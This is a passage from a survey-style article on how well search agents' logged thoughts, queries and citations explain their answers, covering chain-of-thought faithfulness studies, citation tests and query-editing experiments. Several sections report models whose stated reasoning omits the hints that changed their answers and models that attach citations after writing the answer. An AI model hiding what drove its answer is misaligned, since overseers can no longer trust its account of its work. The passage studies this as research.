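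An agent can do perfectly on the first kind and still give a false account of its reasoning. Suppose someone asks the Curious question and adds, "I'm fairly sure it's Kentwood." The agent works out that the singer is Britney Spears, searches for "Britney Spears hometown", and finds that she grew up in Kentwood, Louisiana. It writes in its thought that she comes from Kentwood, then gives Kentwood as her birthplace. The query follows from the thought, the thought reflects the page, and the answer appears in the thought. If the agent settled for her hometown because of the user's remark, the log contains no sign of it.

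Researchers have repeatedly found this kind of omission in models that reason without searching. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that hints in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, 39%.

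Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The problem was much worse in some models than in others, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, much as Search-R1's score changed with its judge.

A model's thoughts can also mention influences that its answer omits. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examined about 10,500 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its thoughts but not in the answer it showed the user, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. This is a good reason to keep the thoughts in the log, even though they will omit some influences.

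In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's reasoning affected its answer by cutting the reasoning short at different points, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The model could already answer most of the science questions without writing out any reasoning. For search agents, this suggests that thoughts may matter least on questions the model can already answer. Lanham and colleagues note, however, that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer can still be an accurate account of how it got there.

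A more recent experiment gives much weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent's answers to general-knowledge and science questions almost always stayed the same, while its answers to mathematical questions usually changed. The results cover only about 30 runs, and the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in a later step. In those runs, the later reasoning may well have produced the answer.

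Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and applied other tests, such as replacing it with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, over half of this reasoning passed another test. Hints could also influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned them.

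This correction is fair and applies to search agents. The query "Britney Spears birthplace" may be a true part of the explanation even if the thought leaves out why the agent trusted one page over another. But another of Zaman and Srivastava's results is less reassuring than they suggest. Across 16 samples of its reasoning, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once, but a user normally sees only one run. For hints in the prompt's formatting or hidden data, extra samples made hardly any difference.

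### What a consistency check is good for

Even if the thoughts aren't fully trustworthy, checking them for consistency seems worthwhile. If an agent writes that it will look for the husband and then searches for the son, the thought is at best an incomplete account of the query, and a reader can see this without knowing what happened inside the model. A low consistency score is a reason to read the log, but it doesn't prove unfaithfulness, because the agent may have written no thought about the query or may have used a document without mentioning it.

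The check also takes little work. A scorer reads each saved run once, and for think-answer it only has to look for a string. To find out whether a thought caused a query, someone has to change the thought and run the agent again, probably several times. Nobody is likely to do that for every step when an agent makes 30 searches per question. But a few lines of code could flag every run in which an agent sends the same query twice in a row, as Search-R1 did for Louisa Goldman, and a person could read those runs first.

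## Did the model need the search, or did it already know?

An agent's thoughts, queries and answer can agree perfectly even if the agent could have given that answer without searching. In that case, its log records the search accurately but explains the answer poorly. Researchers can test whether the search mattered by tracing where the words in the queries came from and checking whether the agent would have given the same answer after reading something else.

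### Where the words of a query come from

Ning, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Search in the Wild*, measured how often new words in a query had already appeared in search results. They studied 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. The logs contain the queries but not the results, so Ning and colleagues reran the queries, which works because the service searches a fixed copy of the web.

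They call their measure the context-driven term adoption rate, or CTAR:

$$\mathrm{CTAR}_k = \frac{|N_{k+1} \cap R_{1:k}|}{|N_{k+1}|}$$

Here $N_{k+1}$ is the set of words in query $k+1$ that weren't in query $k$, leaving out common words such as "the". $R_{1:k}$ is the set of words in the results of the first $k$ queries. In the Curious run, the agent searched for "Curious fragrance information" and then for "Britney Spears birthplace". All three words of the second query are new. The first results contained "Britney" and "Spears", so if they didn't contain "birthplace", the score is two thirds.

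On average, 54.35% of new words had appeared in earlier results, and 48.54% in the results of the previous query. The rate depended heavily on how the agent had changed its query. A language model sorted these changes into four kinds.

| Change from one query to the next | Share of all changes | New words found in earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowing the search | 21.8% | 78.4% |
| Moving to another aspect of the topic | 37.1% | 69.6% |
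| Broadening the search | 9.0% | 53.0% |
| Repeating the query with little or no change | 32.2% | 20.9% |

Repeated queries bias the overall average downward. An exact repeat has no new words, so it scores 0, as though the agent had ignored its results. Without the repeats, the average is about 70%.

However, some of the overlap must be due to chance. A search can return several long web pages, which will contain many words the agent would have used anyway. A word also counts as new if the agent used it two queries ago but not in the last query, and the results of that older query very likely contain it.

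The words that weren't in the results didn't all come from memory either. "Birthplace" probably came from the user's question, which asked where the singer was born. The service couldn't log that question because it never received it. Ning and colleagues treat the overlap as a sign that a query fits the earlier results, but don't claim that the results caused the query.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) studied harder questions and found that agents relied more on their own ideas. It used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 very hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, where people have marked which documents help answer each question. For every query, the researchers checked whether its key information had first appeared in the search results or in the model's own reasoning. With every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's reasoning, and the share rose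 above 60% in later rounds.

The two findings are compatible because an agent can copy most of a query's words from a page and add one guess of its own, and the guess may be the part that matters. The questions also differ, since almost 89% of the sessions that Ning and colleagues labelled were searches for facts, while a BrowseComp question typically lists obscure clues that the agent has to turn into a guess.

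A query that starts in the model's reasoning doesn't have to come from memory, though. An agent might read two pages, work out from them that a film came out in 1987, and write "1987" in its thought before the date had appeared in any page it read. The method would count the next query as the model's own, even though the agent couldn't have written it without the pages.

### Confirming a guess or discovering a name

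The order of events provides a stricter test. Suppose that two agents answer the question about the singer behind Curious as follows:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| First query | Curious women's fragrance singer | Britney Spears Curious fragrance |
| First results | Name Britney Spears | Name Britney Spears |
| Second query | Britney Spears birthplace | Britney Spears birthplace |
| Second results | Give McComb, Mississippi | Give McComb, Mississippi |

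Someone who sees only the second query can't tell these runs apart. In run B, the agent wrote the singer's name before it had read anything, so it must have remembered or guessed the name and used the first search to confirm it. In run A, the name appeared in the results before the agent used it in a query, so the agent may have discovered it there.

Wen and Li (2026) applied this test in *AGENTDOXX* to agents that had to name the person a text was about. They count a case as corroboration if the agent put the right name in a query before the round in which the name first appeared in the results, or during that round. The same round counts because some agents send several queries at once, before any results come back. If the name appeared in the results first and in a query only later, they call the case consistent with discovery.

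They then reran two of the models without a search tool, which is a good check on the labels. In the corroboration cases, Kimi K3 still named the right person 81% of the time and GLM-5.3 Flash 80%. In the discovery cases, the figures were only 25% and 18%. So the order of events was a fairly good guide to whether the model could have named the person without the search.

The test is better at ruling out discovery than at proving it. If a name appears in a query before it appears in any result, the agent can't have read it there. If the name appears in the results first, the agent may have read it there or remembered it, as the 25% and 18% suggest. The test also can't show that a search was useless. About a fifth of the corroborated answers were wrong without search, perhaps because the agent had several guesses and needed the results to choose between them.

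An agent's accuracy doesn't show whether it mostly corroborates answers or discovers them. The five best agents all named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Corroboration and discovery were about equally common with Kimi K3, but discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration with two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting.

A more serious weakness is that the agent may never write its guess in a query. *PaperSearchQA* (2026) used Search-R1's training method to teach small models to answer questions from 16 million biomedical abstracts. One question asks which brain region contains the nuclei that secrete certain hormones acting on the heart. The agent names the hypothalamus in its thought and writes that it will verify this, but its query begins "brain region nuclei responsible for" and doesn't mention the hypothalamus. Another question asks which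 type of algae causes mastitis in cattle. For this one, the agent picks out the key terms, searches for "algae causing mastitis in cattle" and answers "Prototheca".

Both queries reword the question. A reader can tell that the first agent was confirming an answer only from its thought, where it wrote the answer. The second agent might also have known about *Prototheca* and not mentioned it. Without searching, the models could answer about 16% to 30% of the questions, depending on the model, the prompt and the dataset.

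The researchers noticed that agents went straight to picking out keywords much more often as training went on. If this is right, a well-trained agent may leave fewer signs of what it already knew. The agents also tended to answer right after reading, with very little reasoning about the documents, which fits the low information-think scores of some other agents. The researchers suggest this may be because the questions are simple to answer once the model has the right abstract. They based these observations on reading runs by hand and give no counts. Each question also needs only one document, so the agents had less reason to write about what they had read than on a multi-hop question.

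### When agents find the evidence and when they don't

Knowing where a name came from doesn't tell us whether the answer depended on the search. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, all with the same search tool and documents. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Those that did answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that didn't.

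This is strong evidence against the idea that agents search mostly for show on hard questions. If they already knew the answers and ignored what they found, retrieving a gold document would make little difference to their accuracy. The comparison is between agents answering the same question, so the result can't be due to some questions being easier than others. It isn't due to longer searches either. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, got 74.1% of all questions right with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, got 38.0% right with a median of 33.

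But the agents that found gold documents may also have known more. Suppose one agent remembers the answer to a question, searches for it by name, retrieves a gold document about it and gives the answer it already had. Another agent that doesn't remember the answer doesn't know what to look for and never finds the document. The figures would be the same if the first agent had learned the answer from the document. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate skill at writing queries from queries informed by prior knowledge.

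They do take the 2.2% as a sign that agents almost never answer these questions from memory alone. That may be true of agents that are searching, but the models could still have known the answers. In another experiment in *LiveBrowseComp*, the researchers removed every helpful document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and let agents search what was left. They also gave the questions to the same models without a search tool. The table includes the three models that Liu and colleagues also tested. A question counts as correct if at least one of four attempts was right.

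| Model | No search tool | Search, with all helpful documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six models tested | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The models did much worse with a useless search than with no search, so they must have known some answers that they failed to give after searching. Perhaps the irrelevant documents led them to different answers, or they dropped a correct guess because they couldn't confirm it. A low score after a failed search is therefore weak evidence about what a model knows.

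The same experiment supports Liu and colleagues on the more important point. The agents didn't ignore their search results, even when they already had the answer in memory. If they had, they would have done as well with useless documents as with none. Of the four kinds of model that could have produced the Armada log, these agents look more like the ones that search step by step or to confirm than the one that searches out of habit.

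Memory can also supply the candidates for a search without supplying the answer. One question describes a US state through clues such as the height of its capitol building and its population growth. The state is Idaho, and the answer is its state bird, the mountain bluebird. Kimi K2.6 checked the clues against candidates including Austin, Olympia, Sacramento and Phoenix until it reached Idaho. These names probably came from memory, since a model hardly needs a web page to list state capitals, but it had to search to find out which candidate was right. If the model put "Idaho" in a query before any result mentioned it, the timing test would class this as corroboration, even though the model was still looking for the answer.

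GLM 5.1 got the same question wrong. One clue says that the state borders a region of a neighbouring country, and the agent took this to mean the state could be outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted the remaining clues to fit, and answered with the Himalayan monal.

Retrieving a gold document didn't guarantee a right answer. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were almost equally accurate, at 69.2% and 68.6%, but tended to fail in different ways. Kimi K2.6 had retrieved a gold document in 52.0% of its failed runs, while most of the other five agents' failures came in runs that never retrieved one. *LiveBrowseComp* also checks whether agents used helpful documents after retrieving them. Evidence from such a document appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. An agent can use a page without writing about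 it, so the true rate may be higher, but a good query followed by a good result is not enough to show that the agent learned from the result.

### Answers without opening a document

Some agents search but don't open any of the results. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents one tool that returns five search results with short snippets and another that opens the full passage. GPT-5 mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, often answered without opening a passage. Roh and Han reran those questions with software that rejected any answer until the agent had opened one.

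| Dataset | Answers without opening a passage | Share of these that were correct | Change when the agent had to open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 215 of 1,000 | 58.1% | +14.9 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 261 of 1,000 | 42.1% | +19.9 points |
| MuSiQue | 617 of 1,000 | 22.5% | +14.9 points |

Even when the agent answered without opening a passage, it had seen the snippets. The 58.1% on HotpotQA could therefore come from snippets, memory or lucky guesses, and the experiment doesn't separate these. The gains do show that the agent could have answered more questions correctly by reading pages it had already found. It skipped reading most often on MuSiQue, whose makers tried hardest to write questions that need every step.

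An agent can send a sensible query, get the right page in the results, and answer without opening it. The query alone doesn't show this, so a useful log should also record which passages the agent opened. How much this matters depends on the search tool. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, each result came with a snippet of up to 512 tokens, and snippets made up most of the text in the agents' contexts, so an agent could learn a lot without opening a page.

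The agent answered more accurately when it had to open a passage itself than when it was given one. Roh and Han tried adding the text of the top result to the agent's context whenever it was about to answer without reading. Over all 1,000 questions in each dataset, this changed accuracy by −0.1 points on HotpotQA, −7.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and +3.9 on MuSiQue. Requiring the agent to open a passage itself raised accuracy by 3.2, 5.3 and 9.4 points, respectively. Roh and Han suspect that choosing to read makes a difference, but they don't regard this as settled.

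More reasoning doesn't reliably get a model to read before it answers. GPT-5 mini read more dependably at a medium reasoning setting, where forcing it to read brought no benefit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, allowing up to 1,024 tokens of hidden thinking made answers given without reading more common on all three datasets, by 42.6 points on MuSiQue. It also lowered accuracy. Perhaps the extra thinking made the model more likely to work out an answer itself.

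### Citations attached after the fact

Citations let a reader trace an answer back to the query that retrieved the cited passage, but only if the model used that passage to write the answer. The model could instead have written the answer from memory and then looked for a passage to cite.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this by having a model answer a question from five passages and cite one of them after each sentence. They then copied four consecutive words from one of its sentences, added them to the end of a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. They left the originally cited passage in place and unchanged.

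In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Another of the five passages was a plot summary of a Batman television episode, unrelated to Ledger or the film. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions but not to search, moved its citation in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of the sentences tested on two datasets based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a dataset that uses other web pages. The planted words caused these changes, since removing them restores the original prompt and the model gives its original citations again.

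Search-R1 and ReSearch, which started from the same Qwen model, were neither clearly better nor worse. A third search agent, R-Search, moved its citations somewhat more often on the web pages. This isn't surprising, since an agent can receive its full outcome reward for a right answer even if the citation is wrong.

Khan and Bhuyan interpret a moved citation as a sign that the model wrote its answer first and found a source for it afterwards. They admit a more charitable interpretation, which is that the passage contains part of the answer once the words are added, and the prompt tells the model to use the passages. In the Joker case, the altered summary is about the Joker and ends by naming the actor, so citing it isn't absurd. But a careful reader would have kept citing the passage about Ledger, because it supports the whole claim.

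Even on the less charitable interpretation, the model may well have got the answer from the passage about Ledger and then cited the wrong passage, so the results don't show that the answers came from memory. The experiment also gave the search agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the rate could be different in their usual setting. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a citation as proof of which query led to the answer.

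### Removing one document in mid-run

A more direct way to find out whether an agent used a document is to take it away. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions:

1. They ran the agent normally and saved the log. Each search gave it up to ten documents.
2. They deleted one of the documents it had read and left the others in place.
3. They kept everything before that point as it was and let the agent continue from there.
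4. They compared the two runs. The document had helped if, without it, the answer was worse, the next query retrieved less gold evidence, or the agent needed more searches.

Repeating this for each document in the runs with more than one search gave them 23,322 comparisons.

One question asks for the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii. A model given only the passage that names Linda Lingle can't tell what her party was, so by the usual measure the passage is useless. But it supplies the name needed for the next query. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call this bridge evidence. The most important document in a log may therefore be one that doesn't contain the answer, and the query after it is the best clue to its importance.

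Deleting the passage can also answer questions that the timing test doesn't. If the agent then stops searching for Lingle, it got her name from the passage. If it still searches for her, it already had the name or found it in another document.

Across all the comparisons, a document's usefulness on its own was almost uncorrelated with its effect on the run (−0.026). About 35.7% of the documents helped the run despite being useless on their own. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that this percentage isn't a separate finding. Hardly any document was useful on its own and about 37% helped the run, so the expected figure would be 35.6% if the two were unrelated. When they judged usefulness by search-engine scores instead, the 35.7% fell to 27.2%.

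The typical deletion changed nothing, and on average deletions improved the answers slightly, by about 0.02 in F1, so improvements from some deletions must have offset the harm from others. These results don't show that a third of the documents were essential. Much of the effect could be noise, since even a small change to a model's context can change its output. Comparing deletions with a neutral change, such as swapping two irrelevant documents, would show how much of the effect comes from the documents themselves.

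The evidence about names is more convincing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked at the names of people, places and other things that the documents mention. Names that were more common in the gold documents than in the rest appeared in the next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in other documents. This fits the idea that agents pick useful names out of what they read.

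However, the count seems to include names that were already in the question, such as "Hawaii", and these are likely to appear in both the gold documents and the next query. The researchers also expected the useful names to come mainly from bridge documents, but the full experiment didn't confirm this.

### When to trust a query log

A question's difficulty doesn't reliably show whether the model needed to search. People can spend two hours on a BrowseComp question and give up, but MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly without a search tool in at least one of four attempts. The questions are hard because their answers are hard to find, but a model doesn't need to search for an answer it has already memorized.

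A better guide to whether the model needed the search is whether it could have known the answer. For *LiveBrowseComp*, annotators wrote 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model got less than 2% right. With search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although both sets took people about the same effort. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) reports similar results for questions built from recent information. Leading models scored below 11% without web tools and below 50% with them.

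When an agent answers such a question correctly, the search almost certainly mattered, and at least some of the queries probably led to the answer. Many of the others may have contributed nothing. In tests by Liu and colleagues, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches turned up no new evidence. To work out which queries contributed, a reader can start with those that introduce a name from an earlier result.

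For an ordinary question, asking the model several times with the search tool switched off gives a rough idea of whether it needed to search. If it keeps giving the right answer, its queries may only have confirmed what it already knew, and the log is weak evidence of where the answer came from. If it never does, the log is stronger evidence. It would also help to test the individual steps. A model might know that Ernest Cline wrote *Armada* but not which of his novels Spielberg adapted. In that case, the search for the author was probably unnecessary, but the search for the adapted novel wasn't.

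What the model remembers can also be wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) studies this situation by starting agents off with their own earlier mistakes. A query to confirm a remembered answer is then important because its results give the agent a chance to correct that answer.

Queries may be easier to trust as explanations of wrong answers than of correct ones. An agent that answers correctly may have known the answer before it searched. When GLM 5.1 incorrectly answers "Himalayan monal" after a series of searches about Uttarakhand, it matters much less where the idea came from. The queries show that the agent was looking in the wrong country.

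## What changes when a person edits a query?

If an agent searches for the state bird of Uttarakhand when the question is about Idaho, anyone reading the log can type a better query. The retriever will then return different documents. The answer is less certain to change, because the agent still has to read those documents and writes all the later queries itself.

### How an edit travels through a run

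Suppose a person replaces the query $q_k$ with $q_k'$. In the retrieval loop, the change travels like this:

$$q_k' \;\rightarrow\; D_k' \;\rightarrow\; C_{k+1}' = C_k + D_k' \;\rightarrow\; q_{k+1}' = G(q, C_{k+1}')$$

The model writes the next query, $q_{k+1}'$, itself, and that query can build on the correction or undo it.

GoldEn Retriever has little opportunity to undo an edit, because it makes only two searches and its query writers take only the question and the documents as input. A search agent's context also contains its own thoughts and earlier queries, which stay in place when someone edits a query. For example, an agent working on the Armada question might write in a thought that the author is Garrett Mattingly, a historian who wrote a book called *The Armada*. It then searches for "Garrett Mattingly novels", and a person changes this to "Ernest Cline novels". The agent's context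 now has a page about Cline right after its own statement that the author is Mattingly. The agent might continue with Cline, or it might treat the search as failed and look for Mattingly again.

Agents do go back to old queries. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that their agents do this by default when other strategies fail. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instruct their agent never to repeat a query, which would rule out an exact copy but not a variant such as "books by Garrett Mattingly". Editing the thought as well, or telling the model that a person changed the query, would probably help.

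### A worked edit with BM25

With a sparse retriever, a person can work out what an edit will do to the ranking. BM25 gives document $d$ this score for query $q$:

$$\text{score}(d,q) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{N - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\right)\cdot \frac{f_{w,d}\,(k_1 + 1)}{f_{w,d} + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

The score adds one term for each query word $w$. The logarithm is the word's weight, which is larger when fewer of the $N$ documents contain the word ($n_w$). The fraction grows with the word's count in the document, $f_{w,d}$, but each repetition adds less than the one before. It also adjusts for the document's length $|d|$ relative to the average length $L$. The settings $k_1$ and $b$ are often 1.2 and 0.75.

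Take a collection of three documents:

- **Novel:** "Armada is a 2015 science fiction novel by Ernest Cline"
- **Historian:** "Garrett Mattingly, author of The Armada, was an American historian"
- **Cline:** "Ernest Cline wrote Ready Player One. Cline lives in Texas."

Each document has ten words, so length makes no difference. The fraction is $2.2/2.2 = 1$ for a word that appears once and $4.4/3.2 = 1.375$ for a word that appears twice. "Armada", "Ernest" and "Cline" each appear in two of the three documents, so each has a weight of $\ln(1 + 1.5/2.5) = 0.470$. "Author" and "novel" each appear in only one, so each has a weight of $\ln(1 + 2.5/1.5) = 0.981$.

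| Document | "Armada author" | "Ernest Cline" | "Armada novel" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.470 | 0.470 + 0.470 = 0.940 | 0.470 + 0.981 = 1.451 |
| Historian | 0.470 + 0.981 = 1.451 | 0 | 0.470 |
| Cline | 0 | 0.470 + 0.646 = 1.116 | 0 |

The query "Armada author" ranks the historian's document first because only that document contains the word "author". Changing the query to "Ernest Cline" reverses the order. The historian's document now ranks last because it contains neither word, and Cline's document ranks above the novel's because it contains his surname twice.

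A person who has never heard of Cline can also fix this search by changing the query to "Armada novel". This returns the novel's document first, and that document contains Cline's name. Edits like this are more realistic than the oracle queries in GoldEn Retriever, which came from a program that was given the document to find.

Software can show how much each query word added to a document's score. *ITERKEY* (Hayashi, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2025) uses BM25 partly because it makes each keyword's contribution explicit. If a search engine adds its own rules, as GoldEn Retriever's did for page titles, the software has to show those too.

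### Why the same edit is harder to predict with a dense retriever

A dense retriever scores a document by comparing two vectors, so an edit changes the score by

$$\big(E(q') - E(q)\big)\cdot E(d)$$

where $E$ is the neural network that produces the vectors. The network reads the whole query at once, and "Armada" can affect the vector differently next to "author" than next to "novel". The score is therefore not a sum of separate contributions from each word.

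A good dense retriever would very likely also put Cline's page first for "Ernest Cline". Its response to smaller edits is harder to predict. If someone changes "Armada author" to "Armada writer", BM25 gives the novel and the historian the same score, because none of the three documents contains "writer". With a dense retriever, the person would have to run the query to find out how the two scores compare.

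In *What the Query Remembers*, Zouak, Mani and colleagues (2026) measured how editing queries affects searches of Classical Arabic poetry. They wrote 244 queries like those someone who half remembers a poem might type. Of these, 164 contained no three consecutive words from the poem. They added half a verse of the poem to each of the 164 and checked how much more often the poem appeared in the top five results.

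| Where the half-verse came from | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (dense) | jina-v3 (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening verse | +37.8 points | +23.2 points | +26.2 points |
| A middle verse | +37.8 points | +20.7 points | +14.0 points |
| Final verse | +37.8 points | +12.8 points | −1.8 points |

BM25 found every poem after the edit, so it gained the maximum possible 37.8 points in each row. The dense retrievers' gains depended on which part of the poem the words came from, and jina-v3 did slightly worse when the query correctly quoted the final verse. The reason isn't obvious, because the retrievers indexed each poem in chunks of three verses, so the last verse wasn't at the end of a long text. A person who remembers a line would have no reason to expect this.

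BM25 is easier to predict, but more sensitive to rewording. Zouak and colleagues took 79 queries that quoted the poem and paraphrased the quoted words by hand. BM25's success rate fell from 100% to 64.6%, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's fell from 86.1% to 67.1%. One dense retriever, gte, lost more than BM25. All these results come from single searches for figurative verse, where meaning and wording are unusually far apart, so the effects are probably smaller on Wikipedia.

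Tests on more ordinary text also show that the effect of a small change depends on the retriever. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compared five kinds of change, including misspellings and paraphrases, and found that synonyms were consistently difficult. But in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026), the dense retriever GTE-Qwen2 scored about 5% higher after a program replaced words with synonyms, perhaps because some of the replacements were useful search terms.

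### Telling a retriever what not to find

If an agent keeps finding pages about the Spanish fleet, a person might change its query to "Armada, not the Spanish fleet". This is a bad query for BM25, because "Spanish" and "fleet" both raise the scores of pages about the fleet. Most dense retrievers also handle "not" poorly.

The standard test dates from 2023. Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023), in *NevIR*, collected pairs of passages that are almost identical except for a negation. In one pair, the first passage says that steel replaced nickel in coins except in the United States and Canada, and the second says that it replaced nickel there too. Each passage has a query that only it answers, and a retriever passes if it ranks the right passage first for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time, but no dense retriever passed more than 12%. They did worse than chance because they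 tended to put the same passage first for both queries. (TF-IDF, an older word-matching method, passed only 2%, but the test was designed to make word matching fail. The people who wrote the queries couldn't use words that appeared in only one of the passages.)

Newer retrievers are better at this, but most still score below chance. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the test. The best dense retriever, GritLM-7B, passed 39.0% of the time, and OpenAI's larger embedding model passed 22.6% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model that reads the query and both passages together, passed 77.3% of the time. Such a model is too slow to search a whole collection, but it can reorder the results of a faster retriever.

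*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) used queries closer to the corrections a person would type, such as one that asks for the location of Friday Harbor Airport "without bringing up Dayton International Airport". Four embedding models ranked the wanted page in the top five for about 94% of the queries, but they also ranked the page about the excluded subject there for 73% to 89%. The exclusion therefore did little harm to finding the wanted page, but it often failed to keep the unwanted page out.

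Kim and colleagues improved this without retraining the retriever. A language model first puts the excluded subject into a short query of its own, $q_{\text{trap}}$. The software then subtracts part of each document's similarity to that query:

$$S(d) = s(d,q) - \beta\, s(d, q_{\text{trap}})$$

With $\beta = 0.3$, the unwanted page appeared in the top five for only 39% to 54% of the queries, and the wanted page appeared almost as often as before. A person with only an ordinary search box can get a similar benefit by leaving out the unwanted subject and adding a word that distinguishes the two, as in "Armada novel".

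### Programs that edit an agent's queries

No published experiment seems to have had people edit a search agent's queries mid-run and measured how the answers changed. A few studies have used programs to change or replace queries, but the purpose was to train agents or test their robustness.

In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) had a language model add, remove or replace one word in an agent's first query. The share of answers that went from right to wrong was about 8.6 points higher for Search-R1 than for their own agent of the same size. Changing one word can therefore affect the final answer even when the agent is free to search again.

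Some of those answers would have changed anyway. When Fu and colleagues ran their agent twice on the same questions without editing anything, it got 8.74% of them right in only one of the two runs. This implies about 4% of all answers would go from right to wrong by chance on a second run. A test of an edit should therefore include a rerun without the edit.

RE-Searcher is more robust because it writes down a goal before each search, checks whether the results meet it, and rewrites the query if they don't. In one run, it retrieved a page about a novel with the same title as what it was looking for, changed one keyword, and found the right page. This process could work against a person who tries to help by editing the query but not the goal, because the agent will judge the new results by the old goal and may replace the person's query with its own. Editing both the query and the goal would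 be safer.

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) comes closest to correcting an agent mid-run. During training, a small model rates each query and rewrites the weak ones, and the agent then continues from the new query. In one example, the agent has to find which actor born on 15 February 1914 stars in *An Annapolis Story*. To check whether this is Kevin McCarthy, it searches for "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", gets a page about the politician born in 1965, and answers "Not Found". When the query includes "actor", the search returns the right man and the agent answers correctly. A person could easily have made this edit without knowing the answer, since the question is about an actor.

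Training with rewritten queries raised average accuracy on four multi-hop datasets from 35.8% to 37.5%. Both figures measure the trained agent searching on its own, so they don't show how often a single edit corrected a failing run. The model that rates the queries also receives the correct answer, which a person editing a query wouldn't have.

Hayashi and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a model's search keywords. Their system writes keywords for BM25, answers the question, checks the answer, and writes new keywords if the check fails. When they replaced the keywords of several models with those from Llama 3.1 70B, the best keyword writer, every model became more accurate, and Gemma 2 gained about 5%. Llama wrote its keywords without access to the answers, so a person might be able to provide similar help. However, they replaced all of a model's keywords rather than a single query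 during a run.

*QREF* (2026) reports a much larger difference, but its runs involved no editing. Agents answered correctly in 26.8% of runs where every batch of queries was effective and in 6.2% of the others. Hard questions probably lead to both bad queries and wrong answers, so fixing the queries would not necessarily close this gap.

### When the right page is already in the results

A query edit can at most put the right page at the top of the results. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (November 2026) tests what agents do when that happens. The researchers took BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and had the model try them again as a search agent, with and without its wrong answer earlier in the conversation. Each search returned five titles with short previews, and the agent had to open a page to read more.

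In some runs, the researchers placed the gold page first in the agent's first set of results. In others, they gave the agent the decisive passage at the start. For comparison, they ran ordinary searches and gave some agents an unhelpful passage. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5, tested on 25 questions, and Nemotron, tested on 26. Where there are two percentages, the first is for runs without the earlier wrong answer and the second is for runs with it.

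| | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a decisive source in an ordinary search | 24%, 32% | 19%, 8% |
| Opened a decisive source when the gold page came first | 40%, 36% | 38%, 46% |
| Accuracy gain from placing the gold page first | 22.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Accuracy gain from giving the decisive passage instead of an unhelpful one | 51.0 points | 22.4 points |

Even with the right page at the top, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the runs. Nemotron's 10-point gain could be due to chance, given the small number of questions. Putting the passage itself into the context helped much more. Similarly, in a separate comparison on 100 questions, agents that received 20 results per search instead of five retrieved 8.6 points more of the gold documents, but their accuracy barely changed.

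How far this applies to other agents depends on their search tools. Search-R1's software inserts whole passages into the context, so the agent can't leave a result unopened, though it can still ignore or misread one.

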